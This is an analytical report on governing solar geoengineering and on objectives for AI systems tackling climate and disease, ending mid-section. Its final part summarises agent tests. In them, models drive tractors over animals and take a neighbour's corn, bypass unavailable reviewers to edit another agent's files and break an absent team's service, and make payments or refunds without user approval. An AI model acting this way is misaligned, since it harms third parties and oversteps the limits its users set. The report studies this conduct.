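More than 600 academics support an international agreement not to use solar geoengineering. *Precaution Means Non-Use* (Wewerinke-Singh, Bruggink and colleagues, 2026) lists five commitments for governments: no public funding for development, no outdoor experiments, no patents, no deployment of technology developed by others, and no support for making it a policy option in international bodies. Ordinary climate and atmospheric science could continue.

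They argue on political grounds that the most serious risks concern who would control the planet's temperature, on whose behalf, and what people could do if that control harmed them. Researchers can't answer these questions by improving their models of aerosol particles. They also distinguish taking part in a decision from having the power to make it, so a community that can speak at a consultation but can't refuse has not consented.

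Their legal argument rests on the precautionary principle, which calls for restraint when an activity may do serious harm and scientists can't yet tell how much. They cite a 2025 opinion of the Inter-American Court of Human Rights that reversed the burden of proof in environmental cases. Under that standard, anyone who wants to use aerosols must first show they are safe.

In November 2026, Margaretha Wewerinke-Singh, a lawyer at the University of Amsterdam, and an international group of co-authors took this further in *Earth System Governance*. The University of Amsterdam's *Precaution means non-use* (2026) summarizes their reasoning. Precaution means holding an activity back until evidence shows that its risks are acceptable. Only full-scale use could show what aerosols do to the climate and ecosystems, and by then people would already be living with the consequences. Wewerinke-Singh and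 her co-authors conclude that governments should not develop the technology at all, because nobody can obtain the evidence safely.

Many governments want to restrict solar radiation modification. In *Options for the responsible governance of research on solar radiation modification*, a briefing for the European Parliament, Erbach (2026) reports that at a meeting of environment ministers in July 2025, all 54 African countries reaffirmed their support for a non-use agreement, citing "significant and uncertain environmental, ethical, and geopolitical risks". Mexico announced a ban on experiments in 2023, after a company launched balloons there without permission. Wewerinke-Singh and colleagues credit Pacific island states with stopping a more permissive resolution at the UN Environment Assembly.

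The argument about testing is strong against using aerosols, since no trial much smaller than the planet could reveal a change in the monsoon. It is weaker against small experiments, because scientists can study how particles clump or fall using amounts too small to affect the climate. A country that never intends to use aerosols may also want to know how somebody else's programme would affect it. The non-use group replies that research attracts funding and creates institutions that make later use more likely.

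The group also refuses to weigh the risks of aerosols against the risks of unchecked warming, because it says the dangers of warming are a reason to cut emissions. This argument holds only if governments cut them. According to Erbach, the world is on course for 2.4 °C of warming even if governments carry out their current plans in full, and the UN climate conference in Antalya ended in November 2026 without agreement on its main decision.

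### The case for research under oversight

A UN Environment Programme (UNEP) working paper published in May 2026 found that solar geoengineering is not currently a viable response to climate change, but presented continued research under globally coordinated oversight as a prudent way forward. Wewerinke-Singh and colleagues object to the paper's statement that "precaution does not mean paralysis". They also point out that it concedes field experiments can't resolve how the global climate would respond.

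Supporters of research argue that a dangerous emergency programme becomes more likely if nobody understands aerosols well. A government facing a run of failed harvests might act anyway, with worse information. They add that future generations may face the decision and should inherit the knowledge to make it. The non-use group's strongest reply is that a government that wants to act won't be held back by knowing more, and may become more confident.

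Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has the best-known public programme on cooling methods. ARIA's *Who decides?* (2026) describes a £56.8 million effort to find out whether these methods could ever be feasible, scalable, safe and governable. The programme funds research on governance as well as on the science. Participants in a British public dialogue set conditions for research, including international coordination and no distraction from cutting emissions (Centre for Climate Repair, 2026).

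The Solar Geoengineering Research Governance Platform, set up in 2026, promotes transparency and accountability in this research. Because it is voluntary, it will mostly attract institutions already willing to be open. Binding rules are scarce. Erbach finds no treaty written specifically for solar geoengineering. The parties to the Convention on Biological Diversity adopted a de facto moratorium in 2010, with an exception for small studies in controlled settings, and reaffirmed it in 2024. That year, the UN Environment Assembly failed to agree on setting up an expert group.

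### Commercial development

Stardust Solutions, an Israeli-US startup, has raised $75 million, $60 million of it in October 2025. Erbach describes its product as a complete system of proprietary reflective particles, equipment to release them at high altitude, and real-time atmospheric monitoring. Peterson and Nicholson (2025), in *SRM Governance Horizons*, report that the company aims to have a deployable system by 2030. In April 2026, Stardust published guiding principles and technical proposals for safety and control.

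There is a reasonable case for this kind of work. Academic research has concentrated on what aerosols would do to the climate and has largely ignored the engineering. Special aircraft would take about a decade to develop, so people would have to wait if they decided aerosols were needed. Purpose-built particles might also help with the free-driver problem, because monitors could trace who had released them if each producer's particles were identifiable. Tracing sulphates is harder.

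A company that has spent investors' money on a cooling system will probably earn most of it back only if somebody uses the system. This creates a conflict of interest much like that of the refrigerant factories that sold carbon credits. Scientists cited by Erbach warn that companies may encourage the use of their products before anyone has properly assessed their safety. Proprietary particles also fit poorly with the Oxford Principles, academic proposals from 2009 that would regulate geoengineering as a public good and require open publication of results.

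Governments may be just as self-interested. Lazard observes in *Planetary Power* (2026) that both states and private firms increasingly appear to be pursuing these technologies for strategic advantage.

### The European Union's position in 2026

The EU opposes deployment but has not called for an end to research. In April 2026, the Council of the EU, which represents the member governments, adopted conclusions on energy and climate diplomacy. Erbach reports that they call for:

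- full application of the precautionary principle to geoengineering;
- close monitoring of geoengineering initiatives;
- a moratorium on the deployment of solar geoengineering.

The Council also said the EU would continue to discuss possible international governance, "including research related aspects". This position is much weaker than the five non-use commitments, which would end outdoor experiments, patents and public funding for development. Council conclusions are political statements, so the moratorium is not yet EU law.

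In October 2025, the European Parliament similarly asked for an EU-wide moratorium on the use of solar geoengineering, a global framework based on non-deployment, and better ways to detect undeclared programmes. It accepted that public money could fund research, provided this did not replace funding for research on cutting emissions or adapting to climate change. Some member states are stricter. Germany excludes solar geoengineering as a climate policy option and funds no research on it.

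### Whether research weakens emissions cuts

Opponents of geoengineering research often argue that the prospect of a cheap way to cool the planet will make people less willing to cut emissions. Researchers call this moral hazard or mitigation deterrence. Erbach finds no evidence that the prospect of geoengineering is causing the continuing rise in emissions. That is only slightly reassuring, because emissions were rising long before the idea attracted much attention, and no government can yet rely on it.

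The more direct evidence comes from a behavioural experiment with almost 2,300 participants. Learning about solar geoengineering changed neither their behaviour nor the climate policies they said they preferred. This counts against the simplest version of the argument, in which ordinary people hear about aerosols and stop caring about emissions. But a survey experiment can't test the more plausible routes, in which an oil company uses the idea in lobbying or a finance minister uses it to postpone a carbon tax.

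Research on aerosols has not been shown to deter people from cutting emissions. But if an AI can substitute aerosols for emissions cuts, we should expect it to do so, as Belaia and colleagues' cost-benefit model does, unless its objective prevents it.

### Three simulated crises

The Centre for Future Generations, a European think-tank, led a project for ARIA that put the governance problem to groups of experts. Danielle Young of the University of Leeds ran three two-day crisis simulations with colleagues from two London universities. In all, 35 academics, policy experts, practitioners and members of civil society groups from several countries played governments and other actors, each with its own aims and red lines. The organizers set the simulations amid international tensions like today's.

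None of the three groups of players agreed on a framework for governing stratospheric aerosols. Strategic competition and national sovereignty drove the negotiations more than the climate did. Players representing states exploited the lack of an agreed line between research and deployment to protect their own experiments. Participants often overlooked the players representing science, especially early on, and misinformation made agreement harder. Countries that could not produce or check evidence themselves were unable to take part on equal terms.

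These results show how talks can fail, but not how likely failure is. There were only three exercises, the players were not serving heads of government, and real treaties take years. The organizers also wrote the red lines, and may have written some that no agreement could satisfy. BISA's *Exploring failure and frustration* (2026), a conference abstract that appears to describe the same exercises, says the aim was to explore possible points of failure without pushing players towards an ideal solution. Young also co-wrote an essay with Möller, *Why we need to explore conflict and competition around solar geoengineering*, which argues for rethinking the technology in an increasingly aggressive political environment. A team with that interest would naturally design exercises in which conflict could appear.

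Both camps can cite the outcome as support. ARIA concludes that countries need independent research, monitoring and expertise, which is what it funds. The non-use group could reply that the players showed that the technology can't be governed. But a non-use treaty is also governance, and rivals who can't agree on where research ends would struggle to agree on what to ban.

The Centre for Future Generations' *Towards governance of climate cooling approaches* (2026) draws on four scenarios set in 2036, written with input from more than 250 people and a separate panel of 22 experts. It concludes from them that independent monitoring is useful whatever position a country takes, because everyone benefits from knowing who is doing what in the atmosphere. The expert panel also judged that any defensible use of these approaches would have to come with faster emissions cuts and a credible way to stop.

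### Which choices an AI should bring to people

ARIA mentions AI safety only as another field in which governments worry about sovereignty and who will act first. Neither Weitzman nor the non-use group discusses how an AI should behave, so any lessons for an AI are untested inferences.

An AI that works for one government but has a global goal could easily become a free driver. If country C told its AI to minimize C's losses, the AI would choose 1.5 °C of cooling. Counting everyone's losses is better but still leaves too much to the designer. The AI would start a programme with w at 3/4 but not at 4/5, so whoever set w would decide for all three countries.

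The AI could find the choices it should not make alone by ranking its plans separately with each affected group's weights. Cooling the planet by 2 °C is worse for all three countries than cooling it by 1.5 °C, so the AI can discard the 2 °C plan without asking anyone. Between zero and 1.5 °C, every increase in cooling helps one country and harms another, so people have to choose the amount, though the AI can forecast the effects.

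Who should decide depends on how far the harm reaches and whether anyone can reverse it.

| Choice | Who decides | If they disagree |
|---|---|---|
| The route of a power line within one country | Planning authorities, after hearing from people along the route | The courts decide |
| Energy crops on land that people farm without legal title | The farmers as well as the government | The AI uses other land |
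| Taking more water from a shared river | The governments of all countries on the river | Existing limits stay in force |
| First use of stratospheric aerosols | All governments, under a voting rule agreed in advance | The programme does not start |
| Ending an aerosol programme | The same governments | The phase-out schedule agreed at the start applies |

Since a veto for everyone affected would block almost any plan, the strictest rules should apply only to effects that people can't escape and nobody can quickly reverse. Even then, if the three countries fail to agree, C's people bear 90 points of loss, and the rule has favoured those content with the status quo. The AI should report that loss openly and carry on with work that doesn't need the disputed consent, such as replacing coal plants where national law allows it.

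The AI could also look for ways to narrow the disagreement. Weitzman's rule involves no payments between countries, but payments might help. If A and B paid for flood defences and hardier crops in C, its people might lose much less at 0.5 °C and have less reason to act alone.

The AI should not manage the decision, because an AI scored on cooling would have a stake in the outcome. It would also choose which plans to show and supply the forecasts, so each government would need its own experts, with enough access to the AI's model to check its claims. Someone other than the AI should count the votes. The AI also should not treat a prediction of how a country would vote as that country's consent, because even an accurate prediction gives the country no opportunity to refuse.

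No body currently has the authority to approve a global aerosol programme, so an AI told to cool the planet should leave aerosols out of any plan it carries out. Whether it may study them is also disputed. Most of those involved would accept simulations of the effects on rainfall, but designing particles or aircraft would count as development, which the non-use group wants governments to stop funding. The AI's operators should ask the public whether it may study aerosols before assigning the work.

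## Worked case: an AI told to reduce the burden of disease

Leaving solar geoengineering out of a plan keeps the world roughly as it is, but a rule that makes an AI hesitate to act against disease can lead to more deaths. Malaria alone killed about 610,000 people in 2024, according to the World Health Organization's *New tools saved a million lives from malaria last year* (2025). The natural target metric for an AI told to reduce disease would be total disability-adjusted life years (DALYs).

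### Building a DALY total

A DALY total adds the years of life lost to early death to the years lived with illness, with each year of illness multiplied by a disability weight. Statisticians calculate the lost years from one reference life table for the whole world, so the death of a three-year-old counts as about 86 lost years in both Malawi and Japan. The disability weights come from surveys in which people judge which of two imaginary patients is healthier.

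The table gives one year of malaria in an invented district.

| Harm | Calculation | DALYs |
|---|---|---|
| 20 children die at age three | 20 × 86 years | 1,720 |
| 5 survivors have lasting brain damage | 5 × 60 years × 0.4 | 120 |
| 10,000 people have two weeks of fever | 10,000 × 2/52 of a year × 0.05 | 19 |
| Total | | 1,859 |

Early deaths make up 93 per cent of the total, so an AI scored on it would concentrate on keeping small children alive. How strongly it did so would depend on whether future years were discounted. The first global burden study discounted them at 3 per cent, which reduces the 86 years lost when a child dies to about 31, and the 28 years lost when a 60-year-old dies to about 19. Later editions dropped the discount, which raised the weight of the child's death from 1.6 times that of the older person's to three times.

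The latest global study, *Burden of 375 diseases and injuries*, draws on more than 310,000 data sources. Bhutta (2025), in *Global Burden of Disease 2023*, notes that the first edition covered only 106 conditions and warns that continued expansion creates new challenges for accuracy and completeness. Aid cuts have made the data worse. WHO reports that countries had to cancel or postpone most of their planned malaria surveys, so an AI's score would depend more on modelled estimates.

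### What the total leaves out

A DALY total doesn't show who gains the healthy years. Saving 1,000 healthy years in a rich suburb scores the same as saving 1,000 in a refugee camp, and if the suburb is cheaper to reach, the AI will go there first. The method also places less value on extending disabled people's lives. Giving ten more years to someone with a condition weighted 0.4 removes 10 years of lost life but adds 4 years of disability, for a net gain of 6.

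The score doesn't account for consent either. One child's death counts for more than two weeks of mild fever in 40,000 people, so a secret experiment that gave 40,000 people that fever and saved one child would improve the score.

Other harms appear in the DALY total only after the AI's deadline. An AI with a one-year target could give artemisinin, the main malaria drug, to everyone in a region. Deaths would fall that year while resistant parasites multiplied, but the resistance would add to the total only once patients stopped recovering. Health officials have already confirmed or suspect drug resistance in at least eight African countries. Damage to ecosystems, schooling or income counts only if it makes somebody ill.

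There is still a good case for using DALYs. A count of deaths would ignore blindness and depression, and a measure based on what patients would pay would favour the rich. A DALY gives a farmer's year of life the same value as a banker's. Health ministries can deal with consent through law and medical ethics, without putting it in the total. This works for a ministry choosing between a vaccine and a clinic, because nobody there would propose the secret experiment. An AI searching through millions of plans might propose it, so it would need those laws as explicit limits.

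### Withdrawing a polio vaccine

Oral polio vaccine contains live, weakened virus. Where few children have been vaccinated, this virus can pass from child to child and mutate until it causes paralysis again. Until 2016, the standard oral vaccine covered three types of polio. Nobody had detected wild type 2 since 1999, but the vaccine's type 2 strain accounted for more than 97 per cent of the 686 paralysis cases in vaccine-derived outbreaks since 2006, according to *Introduction of Inactivated Poliovirus Vaccine* (2015). *OPV Cessation*, from the Global Polio Eradication Initiative, attributes about 200 further cases a year outside these outbreaks to the same strain.

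In April 2016, 155 countries and territories switched within two weeks to polio vaccine drops without the type 2 virus. They also had to offer at least one injection of killed vaccine, which protects a child from paralysis but does much less to stop the virus spreading through the gut.

*Implementation of coordinated global serotype 2 oral poliovirus vaccine cessation* explained the main danger before the switch, which was that immunity would fall as children were born who had never been exposed to a live type 2 virus. Several modelling groups also found widening gaps in immunity, and some African countries ran extra vaccination campaigns in response, as *Impediments to Progress Toward Polio Eradication During 2014–2024* recounts. The forecasts still showed outbreaks trending towards zero after four years. Alleman, Jorba and colleagues (2020) point out in *Update on Vaccine-Derived Poliovirus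 Outbreaks* that these forecasts assumed health workers would control any outbreak quickly.

| Type 2 vaccine-derived outbreaks | January 2010 to April 2016 | May 2016 to April 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Children paralysed | 318 | More than 3,300 |
| Countries with cases | 15 | 43 |

The figures come from the formal evaluation, *Evaluation of the 2016 switch from tOPV to bOPV* (Molodecky and Sutter, 2024). Molodecky and Sutter concluded that "the switch was a failure" and put the cost of responding to outbreaks at more than $1.8 billion. They mainly blamed responses that were slow and covered too small an area. In the fourth year, when cases jumped from 84 to 544, 42 per cent of detections were outside the areas that health workers had vaccinated. The oral vaccine used in these responses also contained live type 2 virus and started new outbreaks. In the Democratic Republic of the Congo, 22 of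 the 26 strains detected came from vaccine used inside the country.

The evaluators worked outside the eradication programme, but the programme commissioned their work and one of its core partners paid for it. A draft published by GPEI (2024) had called the switch "an unqualified failure", and the final version dropped the word "unqualified". Roland Sutter had praised the switch in *Study shows “the switch” was a success* while working at WHO. His change of mind makes the verdict more credible.

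The net harm is smaller than the headline figure. *Immunization Against Poliomyelitis and the Challenges to Worldwide Poliomyelitis Eradication* estimates that the switch and the injections together prevented 150 to 300 cases of paralysis a year among vaccinated children and their contacts. Over eight years, that is 1,200 to 2,400 cases. At their earlier rate, outbreaks would have paralysed about 400 children in that time, about 2,900 fewer than they actually did. By this rough estimate, the switch left 500 to 1,700 more children paralysed than the old policy would have. But the injections could have prevented some of the 1,200 to 2,400 cases without the switch, and outbreaks might have grown anyway, because countries were running fewer preventive campaigns.

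A DALY total includes paralysis, but it did not reflect the falling immunity of young children until an outbreak reached them. Early evaluations had instead checked whether countries had met the conditions for switching. For the next withdrawal, Molodecky and Sutter suggest going region by region, starting where the risk is lowest. They also want the programme to define failure in advance, ask critics to prepare an alternative plan, and review the results every three months. An AI running a health programme should follow the same rules, since a staged withdrawal would have exposed the false assumption about outbreak control while few children depended on it.

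### Cleaner fuel for ships

In January 2020, the International Maritime Organization, the UN's shipping agency, cut the sulphur allowed in most ships' fuel from 3.5 to 0.5 per cent. Yoshioka (2025) estimates that sulphur emissions over the open ocean fell by about 80 per cent. Before the rule took effect, a team led by Mikhail Sofiev of the Finnish Meteorological Institute estimated that it would prevent about 137,000 early deaths a year, roughly a third of those caused by ship exhaust.

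Sulphur particles also reflect sunlight and brighten clouds, so removing them allowed some warming that they had been preventing. The table converts estimates of the extra heat into eventual warming, using the illustrative energy-balance equation from the previous worked case.

| Estimate | Extra heat (watts per square metre) | Eventual warming |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 0.08 | 0.07 °C |
| Typical of climate models | 0.1 | 0.08 °C |
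| Jordan and Henry | 0.14 | 0.12 °C |
| Highest | 0.5 | 0.42 °C |

The lowest and highest figures come from Clean Air Fund's *Cutting shipping emissions and global warming*. The climate scientist James Hansen, who gave the highest estimate, thinks the rule may have contributed to the record temperatures of 2023 and 2024. A scientist quoted by the Science Media Centre says models consistently give about 0.1 watts, and explains that one widely reported figure of 0.2 covered only the oceans. Jordan and Henry, in *IMO2020 Regulations Accelerate Global Warming by up to 3 Years in UKESM1*, give a figure near the middle of the range. *Recent Modelling Studies Systematically Underestimate the Warming from IMO2020 Shipping Regulations* (2026) argues that models misrepresent how particles form in a ship's exhaust and so underestimate the warming. It tests this in a version of the climate model that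 Jordan and Henry used, so other models might give a different answer.

Whether the rule's health benefit outweighs the warming depends on the price put on climate damage. With the damage formula from DICE, the cost-benefit climate model, an extra 0.08 °C costs roughly $90 billion a year, or about $650,000 for each death prevented, and the rule looks like a bargain. With Bilal and Känzig's much higher estimate, the warming costs about $13 million for each death prevented, close to the value that US transport regulators put on a life, and the rule looks doubtful.

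An AI scored on DALYs would have adopted the rule and ignored most of the warming, while one scored on temperature would have kept the dirty fuel. If a government ran both, they would undo each other's work until someone decided how much warming to accept for each life saved.

### How a gene drive spreads

A mosquito normally passes each of its gene variants to half its offspring. A gene drive is a piece of engineered DNA that copies itself from one chromosome to the matching one, so nearly all offspring inherit it. GeneBites' *Decoding Life* (2026) puts the share at more than 90 per cent.

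Suppose 1 mosquito in 100 carries one copy of a gene drive that passes to 95 per cent of offspring. If the drive does its carriers no harm and mosquitoes mate at random, it spreads as follows.

| Generations after release | Carriers of an ordinary gene | Carriers of the drive |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1% |
| 5 | 1% | 22% |
| 8 | 1% | 81% |
| 10 | 1% | More than 99% |

Ten generations take less than a year in warm regions. One kind of drive makes females with two copies sterile, so the population shrinks as the drive becomes common. This kind spreads more slowly than in the table. Another kind leaves the mosquitoes alive but stops them carrying the malaria parasite. Imperial College London's *Imperial-led project brings gene-drive mosquitoes closer to reality in Africa* describes Tanzanian work on the second kind, which uses molecules found in frogs and honeybees.

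Small releases have wiped out caged mosquito populations. *Tools to end malaria are within reach if Africa leads*, an opinion article from Zawya, cites simulations in which wild malaria mosquitoes fall by 72 to 98 per cent. The possible gain is large. Africa has about 95 per cent of malaria deaths, and about three-quarters of those are of children under five. Counting 86 years of life lost per child, these children's deaths alone account for about 37 million DALYs a year.

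The ecological evidence is fairly reassuring about the loss of the main target, *Anopheles gambiae*. A 2019 review led by Tilly Collins of Imperial College London found no predator that depends on it, and it is one of about 3,500 mosquito species. But the review relied mostly on studies of what eats mosquitoes, because nobody has removed the species from a large area and studied the effects. Imperial is also the base of Target Malaria, the consortium developing the best-known gene drive.

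Recalling a gene drive would be very hard. Scientists could release a second drive to overwrite the first, but it would leave engineered DNA in the wild and would have to work without much testing. They could also build safer drives that spread only after very large releases of mosquitoes and die out if people add enough wild ones. Low-threshold drives, which Connolly, Burt and colleagues study in *Considerations for first field trials of low-threshold gene drive*, can spread from a small release, so an escape from a field trial could become a full deployment.

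Nobody has released gene-drive mosquitoes in Africa. *Ugandan stakeholder hopes and concerns about gene drive mosquitoes for malaria control* (Hartley, Smith and colleagues, 2021) reported that the first trials were expected within five to ten years in Uganda, Mali or Burkina Faso. Burkina Faso suspended Target Malaria's work in August 2025, after a small release of modified mosquitoes that carried no gene drive. Target Malaria had obtained safety approvals and local consent (Think Global Health, *As malaria spreads, Africa needs data on gene-edited mosquitos*). Uganda has no releases planned, while Equatorial Guinea is considering gene drives with the University of California. Target Malaria still hopes to hold a first field trial in 2030, according to its *Common questions about gene drive* (2026).

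### A gene drive in an AI's objective

Disability-adjusted life years (DALYs) are a better target than the number of mosquitoes killed, because other mosquito species also carry malaria and could replace the one the AI removed. DALYs also reflect the benefit of a gene drive that blocks the parasite without killing the mosquito.

**Boundary.** The accounts need to include other malaria mosquitoes, other diseases they carry, the animals that eat them, and every country the drive could reach. They also need to include human immunity, because people who grow up without malaria have little resistance to it. If mosquitoes evolved a way to block the drive after twenty years, the disease would return to a population much more vulnerable than today's. The polio programme foresaw a similar gap in immunity but failed to control the outbreaks that followed. The AI should keep enough nets and medicines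 in reserve to cope with a return.

In the baseline, where the AI does nothing, hundreds of thousands of people die of malaria each year, and that number could rise. Mosquitoes in 48 countries resist the insecticide used on most nets, and *Anopheles stephensi*, an Asian species that thrives in cities, has reached nine African countries. A baseline fixed at today's death rate would understate what a new tool could achieve.

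**Measure.** A general measure of change would count every survivor, and everything they went on to do, as a deviation. Armstrong and Levinstein's "probability pump" needs a comparison world, which is easier to find for malaria than for the climate because WHO has certified 47 countries malaria-free. Many of them, including the United States, still have mosquitoes that can carry malaria. Compared with a country like that, a gene drive that blocks the parasite causes a smaller deviation than one that removes the mosquito.

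**Weight.** Suppose, using invented numbers, that a gene drive would save 18 million DALYs a year with a deviation of 100, while more nets and medicines would save 5 million with a deviation of 5. The AI chooses nets and medicines once the penalty weight, λ, passes about 137,000 DALYs per unit of deviation. Once λ passes 1 million, it does neither. A designer who set λ that high to guard against ecological damage would also stop the AI from handing out nets, which are ordinary, reversible and already trusted.

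### The cost of doing nothing

AI papers recognize that inaction can be unsafe, but their usual example is a car that crashes when its driver lets go of the wheel. Malaria is a harder case because nothing unusual happens if the AI does nothing. The deaths are already in the baseline, so the impact penalty for inaction is zero, and the formula treats a world with those deaths as the neutral point for measuring harm. The children who would die have no more reason to accept that baseline than people who might be harmed by a gene drive have to accept its release.

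Delay could lead to many more deaths even if the drive might fail. Suppose a finished drive had an even chance of halving malaria deaths. Each year's delay would then lead to about 150,000 more deaths on average, and a five-year delay to about 760,000. Suppose also that the drive had a 1 in 20 chance of doing some grave harm, which five more years of study would certainly reveal in time. Waiting would be worthwhile only if that harm was at least as bad as about 15 million deaths. It is hard to see how losing one mosquito species could do that much damage.

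Many people think that causing a death is worse than failing to prevent one, and would give extra weight to harm from the drive. Even if that harm counted three times as much, it would have to be as bad as 5 million deaths to justify waiting. The sum already includes option value, the benefit of learning before taking an irreversible step. A heavier weight could reverse the result only by counting a death from malaria as a small fraction of a death from the drive. In *Mosquitoes are a choice*, Rosen (2026) goes further and argues that the technology to eradicate mosquito-borne disease already exists and that people need only the courage to use it.

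The evidence does not yet support Rosen's claim in the case of gene drives. No drive is ready for use in the wild, so some of the years before release are needed to find out whether it works. The 1 in 20 figure is also a guess. An unforeseen harm could spread to countries that never agreed to the release, and a failed release could turn people against vaccines and mosquito nets too. Burkina Faso halted the work even though the mosquitoes involved carried no drive.

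The AI could also fight malaria without a gene drive. Newer nets, vaccines and other tools prevented about a million malaria deaths in 2024, when the world spent $3.9 billion on malaria against a target of $9.3 billion. An AI that raised the missing $5.4 billion and spent it well could save many lives without releasing anything it couldn't recall. If these tools could reach the same children as the drive, delaying the drive would do less harm. But growing resistance weakens the existing tools, and donors have been cutting aid, so the AI could not assume that the gap would close.

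The argument rules out a heavy penalty on change in general, but not a narrower rule. Such a rule could let an AI expand nets, vaccines and treatment immediately, with a modest penalty or none, but forbid it to release a self-spreading organism without staged trials and the agreement of the countries the organism could reach. Whoever imposes that rule should publish an estimate of how many deaths each year of waiting would cause. The AI can prevent some of these deaths by making the trials faster, for example by preparing sites on several islands at the same time, where the sea would slow an escape.

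Think Global Health proposes that independent African-led groups run those trials under national authorities. Developers would supply the mosquitoes and safety data, but would not sponsor the trials or judge the results. An AI that had designed a gene drive would be in the developers' position. It would also be scored on the lives the drive was expected to save, so it should not decide when the evidence is good enough for release.

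## Testing whether AI agents count harms nobody mentioned

Penalties, limits and consent rules work only if a designer builds them in. Many people will instead give a language model a goal in ordinary words, such as "plan how our region can halve its emissions". The model has learned from a vast amount of human writing about what people value, so it might avoid harms that the instruction doesn't mention, as a sensible employee would. Researchers have begun to test this in small simulations of farms, offices and software projects.

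### Animals in the path of a tractor

In *HarvestBench*, Brazilek, Tidmarsh and colleagues (2026) gave nine language models the job of harvesting corn. Each model directed two self-driving tractors across a pasture with nine farm animals and nine wild ones. When an animal blocked the route, the tractor stopped and the model chose whether to drive over it, which used no extra fuel, or go around it, which usually used 2 units. The instructions did not mention animals, but the message at each stop named the animal and stated how much fuel the detour would use.

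The game deducts 10 units of fuel when a model hits a rock. Every model avoided at least 99 per cent of the rocks, so misreading the controls does not explain the animals' deaths. Each model played 30 shifts under each of two sets of instructions. One set listed morality, without defining it, as a third thing the crew would be scored on, after crops and teamwork, and the other didn't mention it.

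| Model | Animals driven over, morality mentioned | Animals driven over, morality not mentioned |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.4% | 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.9% | 84.6% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 2.4% | 100% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4.5% | 98.4% |
| GPT-5 mini | 5.4% | 91.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 17.8% | 99% (reasoning off) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 38.7% | 100% |
| Mistral Small | 88.8% | 92.2% |
| GPT-4o mini | 98.8% | 98.8% |

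The percentages are shares of encounters. About a fifth of the detours used no extra fuel, so any penalty weight above zero would favour those detours. When the instructions didn't mention morality, three models still drove over every animal, as if the weight were zero. DeepSeek's reasoning at one stop was that "there's no downside to driving over the pig".

Saving fuel did not help the models, because no tractor ever ran out. GPT-5.6 Terra harvested the most corn while killing three animals in 30 shifts. These results were not available to a model when it made each choice, but its remaining fuel level was.

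Mentioning morality helped only models that reasoned before answering. The share of animals that Claude Haiku 4.5 drove over rose from 4.5 per cent to 94.3 per cent when reasoning was switched off. The effect also depended on the rest of the instructions. The standard version included four lines about how the tractor works, left over from an earlier design of the game. When Brazilek and colleagues removed them, Claude Sonnet 5's rate fell to about 3 per cent and Gemini's to about 4. The rates stayed about as low when the lines were replaced with the same amount of text about the weather and the radio, so the length of the instructions was not the cause. An AI that runs a climate programme would work from many pages of operating instructions, where one sentence about avoiding harm might have little effect.

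All nine models killed wild animals more often than farm animals, by up to 24.5 percentage points. Brazilek and colleagues suggest that the models were partly protecting the farmer's property, though some of the wild species are also pests, which may help explain the difference. If the models were protecting property, a model planning energy crops might protect someone's pasture but overlook shrubland, which often has no owner.

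Raising the cost of a detour had less effect than changing the instructions. Claude Sonnet 5 hit 17 per cent of animals when a detour cost 1 unit and 38.7 per cent when it cost 8. Terra still spared about 95 per cent of animals at the highest cost.

The game also lets the models take corn from a neighbour's field, and every model did. Mentioning morality made no significant difference. The tractor never stops for a decision about the neighbour's corn, which may be why the models treated it differently from the animals. If so, HarvestBench mainly measures whether a model will accept a loss to avoid a harm that somebody has pointed out. In an earlier test by some of the same researchers, an AI travel agent had to notice harm to animals without being alerted to it. Of the four models that took both tests, Gemini 2.5 Flash did best in the earlier one and worst in HarvestBench.

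### Favours that harm an absent team

The harm in *The Helpful Agent Problem* is much harder to see. Two AI agents work on separate tasks in the same codebase, and each may edit only its own files. If one agent needs a change to the other's file, it is supposed to ask a reviewer, but the experimenters make the reviewer unavailable. The file's owner can still make the change without review as a favour, although it gains nothing by helping. In "trap" tasks, the obvious change breaks a service owned by an absent third team, while a safe alternative would meet the same need. The agents don't know about the damage, and it does not affect their scores.

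Agents from four model families did at least one such favour in 58.8 per cent of runs. In the trap tasks, 43.7 per cent of favours harmed the absent team. At most 1.4 per cent of Claude's favours did harm, compared with 25 to 75 per cent for the other three families. Claude's result shows that a model can often find the safe option without a warning, though Claude also did fewer favours than the others.

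The researchers then tried to reduce the harm, using only a GPT model. One group of agents received a penalty for favours that harmed the absent team. A second received a list of recently edited files whenever something broke, and a third received feedback identifying the exact code that caused the damage. Each group faced 200 trap tasks. The counts below were calculated from the published percentages.

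| Treatment | Favours | Harmful favours | Safe favours | Share harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 155 | 68 | 87 | 43.9% |
| Penalty for harm | 141 | 34 | 107 | 24.1% |
| List of edited files | 165 | 42 | 123 | 25.5% |
| Damage traced to its cause | 174 | 36 | 138 | 20.7% |

The penalty lowered the rate of favours from 77.5 to 70.5 per cent of tasks. Agents did about as many harmful favours under the penalty as with traced feedback, but they did 31 more safe ones with traced feedback. Knowing what had caused the damage apparently helped them find another way to do the job, whereas the penalty made some of them stop helping.

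This is encouraging for software, where a test can reveal the damage within minutes and a similar task soon follows. For slow harms, like those from clearing a peat bog, this kind of feedback would be more useful in a simulation, before anyone carries out the plan.

Simple rules had mixed results. When the researchers told agents to send requests only to the reviewer, favours fell from 86 to 61 per cent of tasks, but the share that did harm hardly changed. Telling agents to edit only what their own task required ended the favours but left the other agent stuck.

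### Asking before an irreversible step

An AI that can't judge a side effect could at least ask before doing something permanent. *Small agents should know what their tools do* trained small language models to do this in a simulated office. Some tools only read information, some make changes that can be corrected later, and some take irreversible actions, such as sending an email or deleting a meeting. Before training, a four-billion-parameter model took 94 irreversible actions without the user's approval in 498 tasks, and after training it took none.

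The researchers then gave the models tools for an online shop that were not in their training. The untrained model paid, cancelled or refunded without approval 7 times in 547 tasks. The trained versions did so 24 to 37 times, depending on their training data. Every trained version paid without asking in at least 13 of 28 purchase tasks. Three other small models also got worse after training, going from 1 or 2 unapproved steps each to between 6 and 45.

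The models seem to have learned to ask when using particular office tools, but not the general rule about irreversible actions. Labelling each tool with its effect and varying the tools' names in training only reduced the unapproved steps from 24 to 19. The overall results would have hidden this problem, because the trained models successfully completed 79 to 83 per cent of the shop tasks, compared with 74 per cent for the untrained model. Larger models may generalize better, but a developer who has trained a climate AI to ask before clearing a forest should still check separately that it asks before draining a wetland.

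### Balancing two stated goals

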